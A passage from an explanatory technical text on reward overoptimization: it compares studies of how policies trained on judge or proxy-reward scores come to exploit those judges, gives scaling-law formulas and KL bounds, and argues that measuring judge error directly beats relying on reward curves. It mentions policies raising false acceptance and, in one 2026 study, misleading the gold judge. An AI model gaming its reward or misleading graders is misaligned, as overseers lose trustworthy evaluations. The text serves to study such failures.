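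| Result | False acceptance rose under every judge | Calibration held, except on hard problems | Agreement held, with more abstention |

Judge quality is probably a large part of the explanation. One measure of quality is the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. This probability was 0.956 for Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge on the policy's own answers, and between 0.68 and 0.89 for Wang's judges before training. Within Wang's study, judges that did better on this measure tended to end with less exploitation (rank correlation −0.69 over the twelve combinations, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

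The judge's size relative to the policy is a less convincing explanation. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was about 15 times as large as its policy, but Wang's 7B judge had a similar advantage over its 0.5B policy, and its false acceptance nearly tripled. The amount of optimization is hard to compare. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy learned from 25,600 responses and Wang's from 9,600 in 150 steps, but Wang used a higher learning rate and more updates. Agnihotri and Kapoor report no KL, and a KL coefficient of 0.001 is far too small to imply a useful limit. Their main result also comes from a single run, so it shows that a judge can stay calibrated while a policy trains on its scores, but not how often this happens or at what distance between policies the calibration would fail.

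### The earlier scaling laws

Researchers had plotted the effects of training on an imperfect reward against KL well before these studies, but they measured average reward instead of judge error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy to maximize the proxy reward while tracking the gold reward.

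The gold reward typically rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold reward with two formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: gain = d(s − kd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(s − k ln d)

The constants s and k depend on the method and the reward model. With s = 1 and k = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL is 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats and successfully tested it up to about 10.

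The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold at very small KL. As d shrinks, the predicted gain per unit of d grows without limit, but the bound for sub-Gaussian rewards allows at most √2 × σ. Gao and colleagues also say that the formula probably fails near zero. Worst-case bounds on judge error are most useful at these small KL values.

They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, and warned against using KL to compare different methods. They noted that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. Wang's runs are an example of the first kind of change, and the coin bound has to allow for the second.

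In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward at any given KL was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, much like stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. This is what one would expect if a penalty reduces irrelevant changes, so that more of the KL comes from changes that raise the proxy reward, including those rewarded by mistake. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings, but a penalty also brought no benefit in the 2026 study of reasoning judges.

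*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. It covers DPO and two related methods, which train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters summarized online posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. In runs with a loose KL constraint, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL did about as well, so the evidence is stronger for the general shape than for the logarithm in the formula.

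Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a developer has M comparisons between responses. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

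The KL part is the same sub-Gaussian bound as before. The data part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so on average the policy can do no better than picking the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of N normal rewards is at most σ√(2 ln N) above their average.

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 nats. The same exponential relation between distance and sample size limits reweighting.

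To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square root of ln M explained about 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted equally well. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy and did no reinforcement learning, so their tests leave out the wasted movement that made up most of the KL in Wang's runs.

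### Why a reward curve is not an agreement guarantee

Average reward can rise while agreement falls. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, and the judge approves all of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. Its error is 5%. After training, 80% of the answers are good, and the judge still approves all of those but now approves three quarters of the bad ones, so its error has tripled to 15%. This change requires a KL of only 0.43 nats. A developer who stopped training at the peak of the gold curve could easily stop at a point like this.

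Conversely, gold reward can fall while agreement stays the same or improves, if the policy gets worse in ways that the judge recognizes. The distance between the proxy and gold curves isn't a reliable measure of judge error either, because overrated and underrated answers cancel in an average.

A fitted curve also describes only the policies that one training method produced. It can predict the next run of the same kind quite well, as it did in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n test, but it doesn't rule out a much worse policy at the same KL.

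These experiments use a model as the gold standard. In their win rates, Rafailov and colleagues assume that GPT-4 stays equally reliable as the policy changes, which is the same assumption that must be justified when calibrating a judge. In the 2026 study of reasoning judges, some policies earned high scores from the gold judge partly by misleading it too.

Finding where the curve peaks requires grading the new policy's outputs by the gold standard. With 500 human labels for those outputs, a developer could instead measure the judge's error directly. If the error were 25%, the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the KL.
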